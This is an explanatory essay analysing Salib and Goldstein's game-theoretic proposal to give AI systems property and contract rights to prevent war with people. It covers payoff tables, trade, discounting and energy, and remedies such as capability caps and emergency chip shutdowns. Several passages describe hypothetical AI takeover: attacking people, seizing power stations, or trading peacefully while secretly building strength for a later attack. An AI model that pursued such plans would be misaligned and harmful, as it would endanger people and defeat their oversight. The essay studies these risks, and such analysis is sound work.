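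They represent this as a game with invented payoffs. An attack here means an attempt to disable the other side permanently.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave the AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. If they attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. Whatever people do, the AI does better by attacking, and the same is true for people. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if both had kept the peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

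Protecting AI systems from deletion might not solve the problem alone. In one version, people make an obedient AI work for them but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500, compared with 1,000 from rebelling. People keep 3,500 of the 5,000 that a one-sided attack was originally worth, which is more than they would get by leaving the AI alone. But suppose a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999. People would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to stop it from rebelling, which would leave them with less than 2,999. They would do better to leave it alone, and the AI would then do better to attack. The AI might also expect people to withdraw the protection later, because it leaves them with less.

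Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. Without enforceable contracts, a buyer might take the goods and refuse to pay, so neither side would risk a trade. With enforceable contracts, an AI system could develop a vaccine in return for computing time. In their model each side gains 3 from every trade, so 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each side, slightly more than a successful attack. A contract not to go to war would be useless, since there might be no court left to enforce it, but both sides would lose thousands of smaller deals if they went to war.

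Those 1,667 trades are the minimum. A side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing, so each has to consider how likely the other is to attack. For the same payoffs, the table shows how confident a side would have to be that the other won't attack for trading to be the better choice.

| Number of trades expected | Value of the trades to each side | Confidence needed that the other side will trade |
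|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,333 | 9,999 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 4% |

Trade therefore makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. Salib and Goldstein accept this and argue that granting the rights early would show AI systems that people intend to cooperate.

They are less convincing about discounting, the lower value that people and perhaps AI systems place on later gains. They leave it out and write that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, less than the 5,000 from an attack. The same is true if each trade has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the last. Larger gains from each trade would make peace easier to sustain, but a party that expected the relationship to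 end soon would still have reason to attack.

There is some evidence that trade reduces conflict. Salib and Goldstein cite lower religious violence in Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims, and an experiment in which Israelis who traded Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Japan bought most of its oil from the United States before 1941, and losing that trade gave it a reason to attack. Trade may be least reliable at preventing conflict when one side can cut off something the other can't replace, as a power company could cut off an AI system's electricity.

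### Would rights pay for a later attack?

The proposal depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein admit that comparative advantage would not protect people if electricity were the main limit on an AI system. They write that the system would then have a strong incentive to "seize global power production for itself and let humans starve in the dark".

Some people hope that more capable AI systems would solve the energy shortage, perhaps by developing fusion power. Chips might then replace energy as the main constraint, and people could be worth hiring again. But the AI would have to wait for the new reactors, while people were using electricity it could take immediately. The danger of an attack would be greatest while energy was still scarce and the AI was already strong enough to seize it.

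Rights could also make a later attack more effective. An AI system might trade peacefully for years, use its earnings to buy computing power or weapons, and attack once it no longer needed people. Salib and Goldstein reply that war is almost certain without rights, so rights would at worst delay it. But they acknowledge that delay could make the war worse for people, because an earlier war might have let them defeat the system while it was weaker and learn not to build another.

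Their reply also depends on the payoffs. They chose a prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case, and they mention that other games might fit. Suppose a one-sided attack were worth 2,500 to the attacker instead of 5,000, because even the winner would lose a lot. Each side would then prefer to leave the other alone as long as it expected the same in return. Peace would be possible without giving AI systems rights, so rights would do less to offset the danger added by the wealth they gave those systems.

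To prevent a build-up, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AI systems could not invest in weapons or political influence, or improve themselves without human oversight, and they might have to report how they used their computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped a system gain power, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone. Salib and Goldstein also think that rights to privacy, self-improvement and unlimited copying would make people less safe.

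These duties are sensible, but they are easiest to enforce while people are still stronger than AI systems, when they are least needed. A system planning to attack later would obey the rules as long as breaking them was risky. Salib and Goldstein therefore also want people to keep some ability to hurt a hostile AI, such as a way to disable advanced chip production in an emergency. Even an unreliable method would help, because the AI could no longer expect to win with few losses.

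Even if property rights removed the motive for violence, people could still lose access to energy. An AI system with money could legally buy power stations, land and fuel, and outbid households for electricity. People would need the protections that a fast-growing AI economy would require anyway, such as a reserved supply or an income that rises with energy prices. An AI system that could go to court might also challenge those protections as unfair to it.

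### Making war less likely

Several of Goldstein's remedies do not require giving AI systems property. Better tests of military abilities, war games and research into how AI systems work would help both sides judge who would win. He also suggests designing AI systems to analyse evidence more as people do, so that the two sides are more likely to agree on the odds.

To limit power shifts, he proposes capping how fast AI capabilities grow and restricting AI systems' ability to improve other AI systems. This would address the danger most directly, because a country or company would have less reason to fight now if it knew it would be in a similar position next year. But it would be hard to enforce, because each rival would gain by secretly exceeding the cap.

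One of his stranger ideas is to give AI systems their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that a war could have a front line and a place to stop. Another is for the two sides to publish price lists that match each human city with a group of AI computers, so that each side would know what it would lose by destroying the other's property. A separate AI state would give people something to threaten, but it would also give the AI systems a secure base, and they would need their own power supply there.

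He also recommends building AI systems with very different designs, because they might find it harder to unite against people. But the variety would make them harder to measure, and if several competed for energy, none could easily leave people's share alone.

Limiting electricity would let governments enforce a cap on AI capabilities for a while, since large data centres are difficult to hide and their power use is easy to measure. But AI is becoming more efficient so quickly that a fixed supply could support a much more capable system within a few years. Governments would then have to keep lowering the limit or test the systems' capabilities directly.
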